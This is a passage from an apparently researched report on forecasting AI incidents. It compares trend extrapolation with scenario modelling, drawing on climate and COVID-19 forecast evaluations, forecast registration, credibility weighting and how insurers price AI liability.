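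Climate scientists have used a version of this test on decades-old forecasts. Their models convert *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, into warming. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 projections. As published, ten were consistent with the observed warming, and 14 were consistent when judged on warming per unit of forcing. A well-known projection from 1988 overestimated warming by about 54%, but its assumed forcing also grew 27% too fast, and its warming per unit of forcing was consistent with observations.

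Several models from the 1970s got temperatures about right because they produced too much warming per unit of forcing but left out every influence except carbon dioxide, and these errors cancelled. The correction made such projections look worse and others look better, and the average skill score stayed at 0.69. Hausfather and colleagues used a shortcut instead of rerunning the old models, and it fails when assumed and actual forcing follow very different paths. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, notes that actual forcing is also uncertain, mainly because of airborne particles.

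### The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

Epidemic modellers have tested scenario forecasts on far more outcomes. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub started in December 2020 and published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. Nearly every round had four scenarios, which combined two levels of two uncertain factors, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant. For each scenario, four to nine teams used their own models to project three months to a year ahead, and the hub combined the results.

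In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) first compared the scenarios' assumptions with what happened. They found data on 19 of the 28 factors, and for 14 of those the real value fell between the two assumed levels at least most of the time. They could not check the nine factors they had no data on, which included distancing measures.

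They then selected the weeks in which a scenario was close enough to reality for its projections to be a fair test of the models. If a variant that the scenarios hadn't anticipated came to account for more than half of US cases, which happened 22 weeks into a round on average, they discarded every later week of that round. This removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For the remaining weeks, they chose the scenario closest to later data on vaccination and variants, or weighted two scenarios equally when the data didn't show which was closer.

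To score the projections, Howerton and colleagues used the *weighted interval score*, which averages the following quantity over several intervals and adds the error of the median:

**interval score = width of interval + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed it.**

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each incident by which the outcome misses the interval adds a penalty of 20. If 600 incidents occur, an interval of 400 to 700 scores 300 and an interval of 550 to 650 scores 100. If 750 occur, the wide interval scores 1,300 and the narrow one 2,100.

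The table shows the hub's score divided by the score of each alternative, so a figure below 1 favours the hub.

| Alternative | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The hub also consistently beat a trend fitted to the previous year's data and extended forward. This is good evidence that scenarios can add something to extrapolation over months, but the results varied widely between rounds. In its worst round for cases, the hub's score was more than three times that of persistence. The comparison also favours the hub because the researchers picked its best-matching scenario afterwards, while persistence produced only one forecast. The four-week forecasts had an advantage over the hub, since they used newer data for most of the period.

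The hub's 95% intervals contained 79% of case counts, 80% of admissions and 78% of deaths. About one outcome in five fell outside the intervals, compared with the intended one in twenty, though Howerton and colleagues call this coverage near the target. Individual teams did much worse, with median coverage of around 40%. The hub averaged the teams' probabilities, which keeps their disagreements in the combined forecast and makes it wider than most single models' forecasts.

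Projections were also poor at predicting changes in direction. They correctly identified whether a count was rising, flat or falling in 43% of cases, compared with 34% for assuming the current direction would continue and 33% for guessing at random. They identified only 24% of the increases, the changes hospitals most need to know about.

Projections were sometimes poor even when the scenario assumptions were good. In the two rounds before the Delta wave in 2021, the assumed range for Delta's transmissibility contained most later estimates, yet the models got the wave's timing and size wrong and had their worst scores of the project. The likely causes include vaccine protection that faded faster than expected and people changing their behaviour when cases were low. A later round used a rate of fading immunity that subsequent studies supported, but still did badly because small differences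 in how immunity faded greatly changed the projections. The models did well during the first Omicron wave, helped by early data from South Africa.

The projections from the scenario closest to reality had the best score in only 57% of comparisons. In the rest, using a less realistic scenario or including the discarded weeks gave a score at least as good, presumably because errors cancelled. Even the closest scenario differs from what happened, so its score still includes some scenario error. Howerton and colleagues suggest that rerunning the models with observed inputs might assess them better, but they did not do this.

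### What carries over to AI incidents

AI forecasters can copy most of the hub's design. They can choose two uncertain factors, such as agent-hours and the share of agent actions that a person approves, and set two levels for each that the real value will probably fall between. Several teams can then forecast every scenario, and their averaged probabilities can be compared with persistence. Forecasters can also state in advance which events would invalidate a scenario, as the unanticipated variants did. For agents, one such event could be a new kind of product coming to account for more than half of all agent-hours.

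The hub had weekly counts of three quantities for the nation and every state, so evaluators could measure how often intervals contained the result. But a yearly total of AI incidents gives only one result a year. Splitting the total by month or type of harm gives more results, but they are not independent, because a single viral scandal can affect several at once.

The inputs to AI scenarios are also harder to check. The US government published vaccination figures, but AI companies seldom publish how many hours their agents work or how often customers approve what the agents do. Without those figures, nobody can tell which scenario happened or rerun the forecast with the actual inputs.

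The largest difference from the hub is the quality of the outcome data. Hospitals reported admissions to the federal government regardless of news coverage. AI incident records depend mostly on news coverage and voluntary submissions, and MIT warns that the reports behind its tracker vary in quality and detail. Suppose late entries raise the 600 incidents in the example to 700. The net error doubles from 100 to 200, but the model's error shrinks from −150 to −50. Scoring the model before those entries arrived would have counted 100 missing records as model error. Among AI incident records, the mandatory reports of US self-driving crashes are the most like the hub's data.

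### Registering a forecast

A forecaster can remove many later arguments by writing down how to score the forecast before the period begins. For a forecast of incidents involving AI agents in 2027, the record could look like this:

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Database snapshot | The AI Incident Database's download of 4 January 2027, saved with the editors' rules of that date |
| Counting rule | Incident IDs with an event date in 2027 in which an AI agent took the harmful action; variants do not count separately |
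| Resolution date | The download of 31 December 2028 |
| Scenario variables | "Fast" if agent-hours in 2027 are more than twice those of 2026, according to named company reports; otherwise "slow" |
| Baseline | Persistence, using the 2026 count in the saved snapshot and a stated allowance for late entries |

Anyone can download the full contents of the AI Incident Database. Saving a copy is necessary because totals for past years keep changing and the database's stated criteria are adaptive, with a growing set of rules. These rules can exclude events that a forecaster might expect to count. For example, a demonstration that altered street signs can fool a vision system is classed as an "issue" rather than an incident until the weakness causes harm. A forecaster who didn't know that could include such demonstrations in the hazard rate and forecast too many incidents.

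The resolution date should allow for the time editors take to add incidents. The AI Incident Database's page on reporting lag covers only the gap between an incident and its first news report, but comparing successive downloads would show how many entries are added in the second year.

The scenario variables need a data source that will exist when the forecast is scored, and a rule for what happens if it doesn't. For example, in case no company publishes agent-hours, the forecaster could name a substitute measure in advance or agree to score only the mixture of the scenario forecasts.

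The record should also include the model's code, the width of its intervals, the probability of each scenario and the scoring rule. Registering the width would have kept Elbashir and colleagues from tuning their intervals to the test years, and registration lends some credibility to the disappointing result OpenAI's researchers reported for GPT-5.4. Epidemic modellers have gone further. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes the shared software they built to run, combine and evaluate forecasts from many teams. AI forecasters could use the same approach to make teams submit the same quantities in the same format.

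### Public questions about AI incidents

Public forecasting sites already fix some of these details. In Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), participants predicted how many healthcare and biotechnology entries the OECD's monitor would show for February to May 2026. The question specified the industry filter, the months and five answer ranges. It was due to resolve from the OECD's chart once the May figures were available.

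The same four months had 59 entries in 2024 and 103 in 2025. On the question's opening day, the forecasts were:

| Range | Crowd's probability | Simple rule that falls in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 75 | 0% | |
| 75 to 104 | 7% | Persistence (103) |
| 105 to 134 | 72.5% | |
| 135 to 164 | 18.5% | |
| 165 or more | 2% | Repeat of the previous year's growth (180) |

The crowd therefore expected some growth, but much less than the previous year's 75%. These forecasts came from the first few hours, so they are weak evidence of what participants thought later. The resolution rule was also loose, because it didn't specify which day to read the chart. The OECD's software can add, merge or relabel entries, and adding two entries to the previous year's 103 would have moved the persistence forecast into the next range.

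The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *How many AI scientific publications will be published by EU institutions* (2022) handled this better, although it wasn't about incidents. It listed the exact settings to choose on an OECD page. It closed on 1 January 2023 and resolved on 24 April, which left almost four months for the data to arrive.

Other questions are about single events. Mantic's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* defined a serious incident as one with a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 in damage, and excluded damaged test equipment. Another question on Mantic resolves yes only if an AI system outside its users' control causes at least $100 million in damage by the end of 2026. It excludes misuse and systems that worked as designed, so forecasters have to predict both whether the damage will occur and how people will explain it.

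In early 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* was a 75% probability that a malfunction would kill at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. If such events happen independently at a constant rate, 75% over seven years implies about 0.2 events a year. A forecaster can use this rate to compare the answer with a scenario model's expected count, but the question will resolve only once, as yes or no.

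None of these questions is conditional on how companies deploy AI. A site could add a second question about agent-hours or another scenario variable, ask for a separate forecast of the incident count under each answer, and cancel the forecasts whose conditions don't occur. Participants would then give both the scenario probabilities and the conditional forecasts needed to compute the log score.

Better data on outcomes may depend on governments. In Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents* (2025), 37 forecasters gave a median probability of 58.5% that the US government will have a public list of AI safety incidents on 1 January 2030.

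## Choosing and combining the two approaches

Forecast scores take years to accumulate, but regulators setting next year's budget and insurers setting next year's premiums have to choose a method now, so their choice depends on the arguments for each approach and on the kind of incident they are forecasting.

### The case for extrapolating

The argument for extending the past record is that the method needs few choices, anyone can backtest it, and it leaves little room for a persuasive story to sway the forecast.

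The fast scenario for the booking agents needed three amounts of use, three hazard rates and a reporting probability. A forecaster who wanted a higher count could have raised any of these seven inputs. A persistence forecast needs only last year's count, but other extrapolations can depend heavily on a single choice. For the AI Incident Database, assuming a constant growth rate instead of a straight line made the 2030 forecast four times as high.

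Backtesting is easier for trend models than for scenario models. Anyone with a saved copy of a database can run a trend model on its early years, while a scenario model also needs data on past exposure, which companies seldom publish. A backtest covers only the conditions of the years in it, so a good result for 2022 to 2024 doesn't show how well a model would forecast after a new reporting law.

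The premise about stories has the best experimental support. The probability that two things both happen can't exceed the probability of either one alone, but people often judge as if it could. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average. Another group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations at 0.47%. Adding a cause more than tripled the average estimate.

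A scenario for AI incidents is usually a chain of causes. If the chain has five steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 33% chance of happening. An outcome that could come about in ten unrelated ways, each with only a 7% chance, has a 52% chance. The chain makes a better story, and Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios favour outcomes that depend on such chains.

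Their experiment is evidence against judging the probability of a whole story at once. It is weaker evidence against multiplying the probabilities of the steps, and no evidence against estimating only the count that would follow if the scenario came about. Rewording the question also reduces the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked for numbers out of 100 men instead, 25% did. When they also asked first how many of the 100 were over 55, the share fell to 11%. A forecaster can do the same by asking first in how many of 100 possible futures companies remove their agents' spending limits, and then in how many of the 100 they remove the limits and incidents triple.

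Detailed stories can also make a forecaster overconfident, because they make other routes to the same outcome harder to imagine. In Harvard Gazette's *Putting the estimate back in estimates* (2014), Granger Morgan, who studies energy forecasts, noted that people who write scenarios often don't say how likely they are. A reader may then take the highest and lowest scenarios as the limits of what could happen. In 2006, NASA Earth Observatory reported on a team whose probabilistic model of carbon dioxide emissions over a century gave results that extended far beyond the range of the published scenarios. The comparison shows how much a few scenarios can leave out, though it doesn't prove the wider range right, since most of the century is still to come.

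A trend forecast also contains a scenario, although the forecaster can leave it unstated. It assumes that use, safeguards and reporting will keep changing so that their product grows as before. Elbashir and colleagues' median of 1,902 incidents in 2030 requires the editors of the AI Incident Database to enter more than five incidents a day for that year, when they have been adding fewer than two. The forecast therefore depends on a substantial change in how the editors work. Forecasters who extrapolate should write down the conditions their number requires in the forecast year and judge whether those conditions are plausible.

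### The case for conditioning

A relation fitted to past data can break down when someone acts on it, as the economist Robert Lucas argued about inflation. In past data, output was higher when prices rose faster, and economists used this relation to work out what a government would gain by keeping inflation high. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) showed that such a relation can arise when suppliers mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own goods. If the government raises inflation permanently, suppliers come to expect it and the extra output disappears, so the relation fitted under the old policy no longer holds.

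Lucas argued that a new policy changes the behavior a model was fitted to, but he thought this was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasts, and he praised how well economists made them. Forecasters already coped with gradual change by ignoring old data and correcting for their latest errors, much as exponential smoothing does. But he argued that good short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. For AI incidents, a trend fitted before a reporting law describes companies that could keep quiet when their agents made wrong charges. Once companies have to report these charges, some will restrict their agents and others will argue that a refunded charge was never an incident.

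Conditioning can also be used for a new system, which has no record to extend. And it can estimate what would follow from a decision, which people making one usually want to know and can't learn from a trend. In practice, though, scenarios don't always help with decisions. Parson (2008), in *Useful global-change scenarios*, calls their connection to decisions about climate and other global changes "weak and indirect", and relates this to the number and variety of people they are supposed to serve. A scenario for "AI in 2030" has the same problem. A company deciding whether to remove a spending limit is more likely to find the variable it needs in a scenario written for that decision.

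The difference between two conditional forecasts may not be the effect of the condition. In year 2, the booking agents caused 0.6 incidents per million in the 500 million conversations where staff approved each charge, and 3 per million in the 100 million where they didn't. A forecaster might conclude that approving every charge would prevent 240 incidents, by cutting the second group's total from 300 to 60. But if companies had skipped approval mainly for complicated trips, where staff would miss more mistakes, approval might lower the rate there only to 2 per million, preventing 100 incidents. If the same staff also had to check the additional charges, a fifth more than before, the rate in the other 500 million conversations might rise from 0.6 to 0.8 per million. That would add 100 incidents, leaving the total unchanged at 600.

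A government is most likely to ban booking agents after a run of serious incidents, so a forecaster who learns only that there will be a ban in 2028 should raise their forecast of incidents before the ban. This doesn't mean that the ban causes those incidents. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, separates forecasts from counterfactuals for a related reason. He notes that Lucas's criticism also applies to Lucas's own method of evaluating policies, and proposes modelling how governments choose their policies as well as how people respond.

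The other weakness of scenarios is that someone who can choose the inputs freely can get almost any number. If exposure, the hazard rate and the reporting probability could each plausibly be half or double the central value, a central forecast of 300 incidents can become anything from 38 to 2,400. The best protection is to make the model reproduce the last few known years first, then change one input at a time so readers can see which choice changed the result.

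### Which approach to use when

The arguments on each side have different force for different kinds of incident:

| Situation | Start with | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent incidents, stable deployment, about a year ahead | The trend in the recorded count | Add a scenario only for a known change larger than the usual scatter |
| Frequent incidents, changing use | The trend in the hazard rate, times a scenario for exposure | Show the result for several rates |
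| New system | Tests and the record of the most similar system, times planned use | Move weight to the system's own record as it grows |
| Rare catastrophe | Several scenarios with wide ranges | Use near misses to check individual steps |
| Evaluation of a policy | One scenario, run with and without the policy | Look for evidence that the policy causes the difference |

**Frequent incidents in a stable deployment.** When 200 incidents are expected, chance alone can easily move the count by 12%, so a scenario is worth building for a launch that doubles use but not for one that raises it by 5%.

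**Frequent incidents with changing use.** Mengesha and colleagues' figures imply that companies filed 9.4 crash reports per million miles of automated driving in 2024 and about 5.5 in 2025. If the operators plan to drive 400 million miles in 2026, they will file about 2,200 reports at the 2025 rate, or about 1,270 if the rate falls by the same proportion again. Repeating the 2025 growth in the number of reports gives 1,940. But it would also give 1,940 if the operators planned only 200 million miles, when the rates imply between about 630 and 1,090.

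The old system's failure rate is the baseline for forecasting a new system's, because OpenAI's simulated deployments did no better on average than assuming the rate would stay the same. Tests matter more when the new system can do something the old one couldn't, such as make charges without a limit.

If no rare catastrophe has occurred in five years, the rule of three from testing gives an upper bound of 0.6 a year, or one every 20 months. That bound is too high to rule out almost any of the rates people fear. A forecaster therefore has to work from scenarios, and should publish the whole range because the central number will mostly reflect judgement. Forecasts should also be less detailed for later years. According to the Harvard Gazette, Morgan suggested using simpler models for longer horizons. A forecast for next year might separate ten uses of AI agents, while one for 2036 might include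 only total use and one hazard rate.

A company can test an approval policy by assigning approval to conversations at random, which removes the problem of the complicated trips. But a small trial won't show what happens when staff have to check everything, so the forecaster must estimate that separately. A government can introduce a rule in some regions first and compare how incident rates change there and elsewhere. The incident count has to come from a source the rule doesn't affect, or a reporting law will look harmful. Lucas adds that outsiders can predict how people will respond to a policy only when those people understand it, so the effects of a rule announced in advance are easier to forecast than those of a series of surprises.

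Many forecasts cover more than one of these situations. A robotaxi company that opens in a snowy city can extrapolate from its record in the old cities, use a scenario for the new one, and add the two forecasts.

### Credibility weighting

Often a forecaster has some record and a scenario, and the two disagree. Insurers have a standard method for a similar problem. A new policyholder has a short record of its own, while the class it belongs to has a long one, and the insurer has to decide how much to trust each. *Credibility weighting* combines them:

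**combined estimate = Z × record-based estimate + (1 − Z) × other estimate, where Z = n ÷ (n + k).**

Here n is the amount of experience in the record, such as the number of company-years. The constant k is the variance of a single unit of experience divided by the variance of the true rates between classes. If results vary widely from year to year, k is large and the record gets less weight. If classes differ greatly, k is small and the record gets more weight, because the average over all classes is a poor guide to any one of them.

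The formula comes from weighting each estimate by its accuracy. Call the variance of one company-year v. An average over n company-years then has an error variance of v/n. Call the error variance of the other estimate a. If both estimates are right on average and their errors are unrelated, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

**Z = a ÷ (a + v/n) = n ÷ (n + v/a),**

so k is v/a. When the other estimate comes from a scenario instead of a class average, a is the square of the scenario's typical error.

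Suppose an insurer wants to forecast incidents next year among 800 companies that run booking agents. It has 40 company-years of records containing 4 incidents, a rate of 0.1, which gives 80 incidents. A scenario in which companies raise their agents' spending limits has a rate of 0.25, which gives 200. The forecaster thinks the scenario's rate is typically off by about 0.065. If incidents are independent, the variance of one company-year is about equal to its expected count, here 0.25, so k is 0.25 ÷ 0.065², or about 60. Then

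**Z = 40 ÷ (40 + 60) = 0.4, and 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 200 = 152.**

Treating the scenario as imaginary experience gives the same answer. With k at 60, the scenario counts as 60 company-years with 15 incidents. Adding the real 40 company-years and 4 incidents gives 19 incidents in 100 company-years, or 152 incidents for 800 companies. This interpretation also helps check k, because a forecaster who would rather have 30 company-years of real data than the scenario should choose a k below 30.

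If incidents come in clusters and the variance triples, k rises to 180, Z falls to 0.18, and the combined forecast is 178. With 600 company-years of independent incidents, Z would be 0.91 and the scenario would barely affect the combined forecast.

The two estimates can be averaged only if they measure the same thing and their errors are unrelated. If the scenario covers all incidents that happen and the record covers only those that reached the news, the forecaster has to apply a reporting probability before averaging them. A scenario that takes its hazard rate from the same 40 company-years as the record would use those data twice. If the companies will either all keep their limits or all raise them, a count near 152 is unlikely, so the forecaster should publish the count for each case with its probability.

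### Why the weight falls after a structural break

The formula assumes that the underlying rate is the same in old and new records. After a structural break that assumption is false, and a long record can give a precise estimate of a rate that no longer applies.

Suppose 30 of the insurer's 40 company-years come from before the agents switched to a new model, and those years no longer help predict the incident rate. Then n is 10 and Z is 10 ÷ 70, or 0.14. If the remaining 10 company-years contain one incident, the forecast from the record is still 80, but the combined forecast rises from 152 to 183.

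Usually old data keep some value. The forecaster can then leave n alone and add a term d for how far the break may have moved the rate, measured as a variance:

**Z = a ÷ (a + v/n + d).**

If d is as large as a, meaning that the break may have moved the rate by about as much as the scenario forecast is typically off, Z falls from 0.4 to 0.29 and the combined forecast is 166. Even a million company-years of data from before the break would leave Z below one half. The weight on the record should rise again as the companies gain experience with the new model.

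### How insurers price AI liability

For the newest AI risks, n is close to zero. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, state that no closed claim histories for AI agents exist yet. (A claim closes when the insurer has settled it and knows its final cost.) When n is zero, Z is also zero, so insurers have to base the whole premium on tests, scenarios and judgement. They can't estimate k from data either, because that takes the records of many policyholders over several years.

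Most large insurers are preparing to stop covering AI. More than 60 of them filed to exclude it from policies in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. Averages of past losses are little help to them because one large loss can outweigh more than a million small ones. In the report's examples, an invented answer from Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to a copyright settlement of $1.5 billion.

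The insurance industry's beliefs about AI losses are largely opinion. In a survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the London market, respondents rated the potential losses in every scenario as "medium" or "minor" on average, but the survey collected no claims data. In the same survey, 27% of respondents thought the testing behind AI systems was inadequate.

A few specialist insurers sell cover for AI risks, some without needing a loss record. Munich Re agrees an error rate with the customer for a particular AI system and pays if the system does worse. It can test the system beforehand and measure almost exactly the quantity that triggers a payment. CSIS reports that other specialists cover inaccurate answers, lawsuits or failures of AI agents, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer.

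Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recommend that insurers use test scores in this way more widely, as "quasi-actuarial data". Insurers would adjust the price for the system's design, safeguards and sector, and track how much each customer uses the system. They argue that agents improve too quickly for loss records to stay relevant, since the length of task that agents can complete doubles about every four months. That is a reason to lower Z, but it doesn't show that losses per use change as fast as abilities do. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells this kind of cover and would gain if others accepted its method.

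Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that its writer has seen no public demonstration that a test score predicts how often losses occur and how large they are. A measured error rate changes with the test questions and the model version, and the insurer selling the policy may also have run the test.

Xu and colleagues propose a way to mix the two kinds of evidence that makes each assumption replaceable. They start with a log of what an agent did for a particular customer, and calculate

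**expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × average insured loss,**

where p is the chance of a claim, v is a discount for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss, and ρ is the share the customer bears. The insured loss is the part above the deductible, up to the policy's limit. With a 1% chance of a $50,000 loss, a $10,000 deductible, v at 0.8 and ρ at 10%, the expected claim is $288. The size of the loss comes from scenarios for now, and insurers can put in claims data when they have them. The premium adds a margin and a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

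In a simulation, premiums set this way differed from the expected loss by $569 on average, compared with $17,700 when every customer of a product paid the same. But Xu and colleagues wrote the rules that generated the losses, and the simulation doesn't test those rules. The result therefore shows how much detail about customers matters only if the rules are right.

Scenarios matter more when pricing losses that hit many customers at once. Trout and colleagues say that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers of AI models, so one defect could produce thousands of claims. Suppose each customer usually loses $1,000 a year, but there is a 1% chance each year of a shared defect that raises every customer's loss to $50,000. The expected annual loss is $1,490 per customer. A formula in Xu and colleagues' paper shows that the standard deviation of the *average* loss never falls below about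 $4,900, however many customers the insurer signs up, because adding customers averages out only the risks they don't share. In most years the insurer would see losses near $1,000 per customer, and a premium based on that record would be about a third too low even before any charge for the risk of ruin.

Trout and colleagues want the industry to build catastrophe scenarios and, for now, to exclude failures of model providers from ordinary policies. Coalition, a cyber insurer, describes a similar division in cyber insurance, where data can make an individual customer's risk knowable and scenario models help with extreme events. For the largest losses, both Trout and colleagues and CSIS look to government backstops like those for terrorism and nuclear accidents.

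Using a crude scenario to price such losses may still be better than ignoring them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that insurers will struggle to tell careful AI developers from careless ones, but argues that even rough estimates of catastrophic cost would make developers face costs they now play down. If the annual chance of a $10 billion loss is between 0.01% and 1%, the expected cost is between $1 million and $100 million a year. An insurer that can't narrow this range can't reward a developer for better safeguards, but it can still charge more for more use. A developer that pays at least $1 million a year then has a reason to limit deployments that aren't worth the risk.
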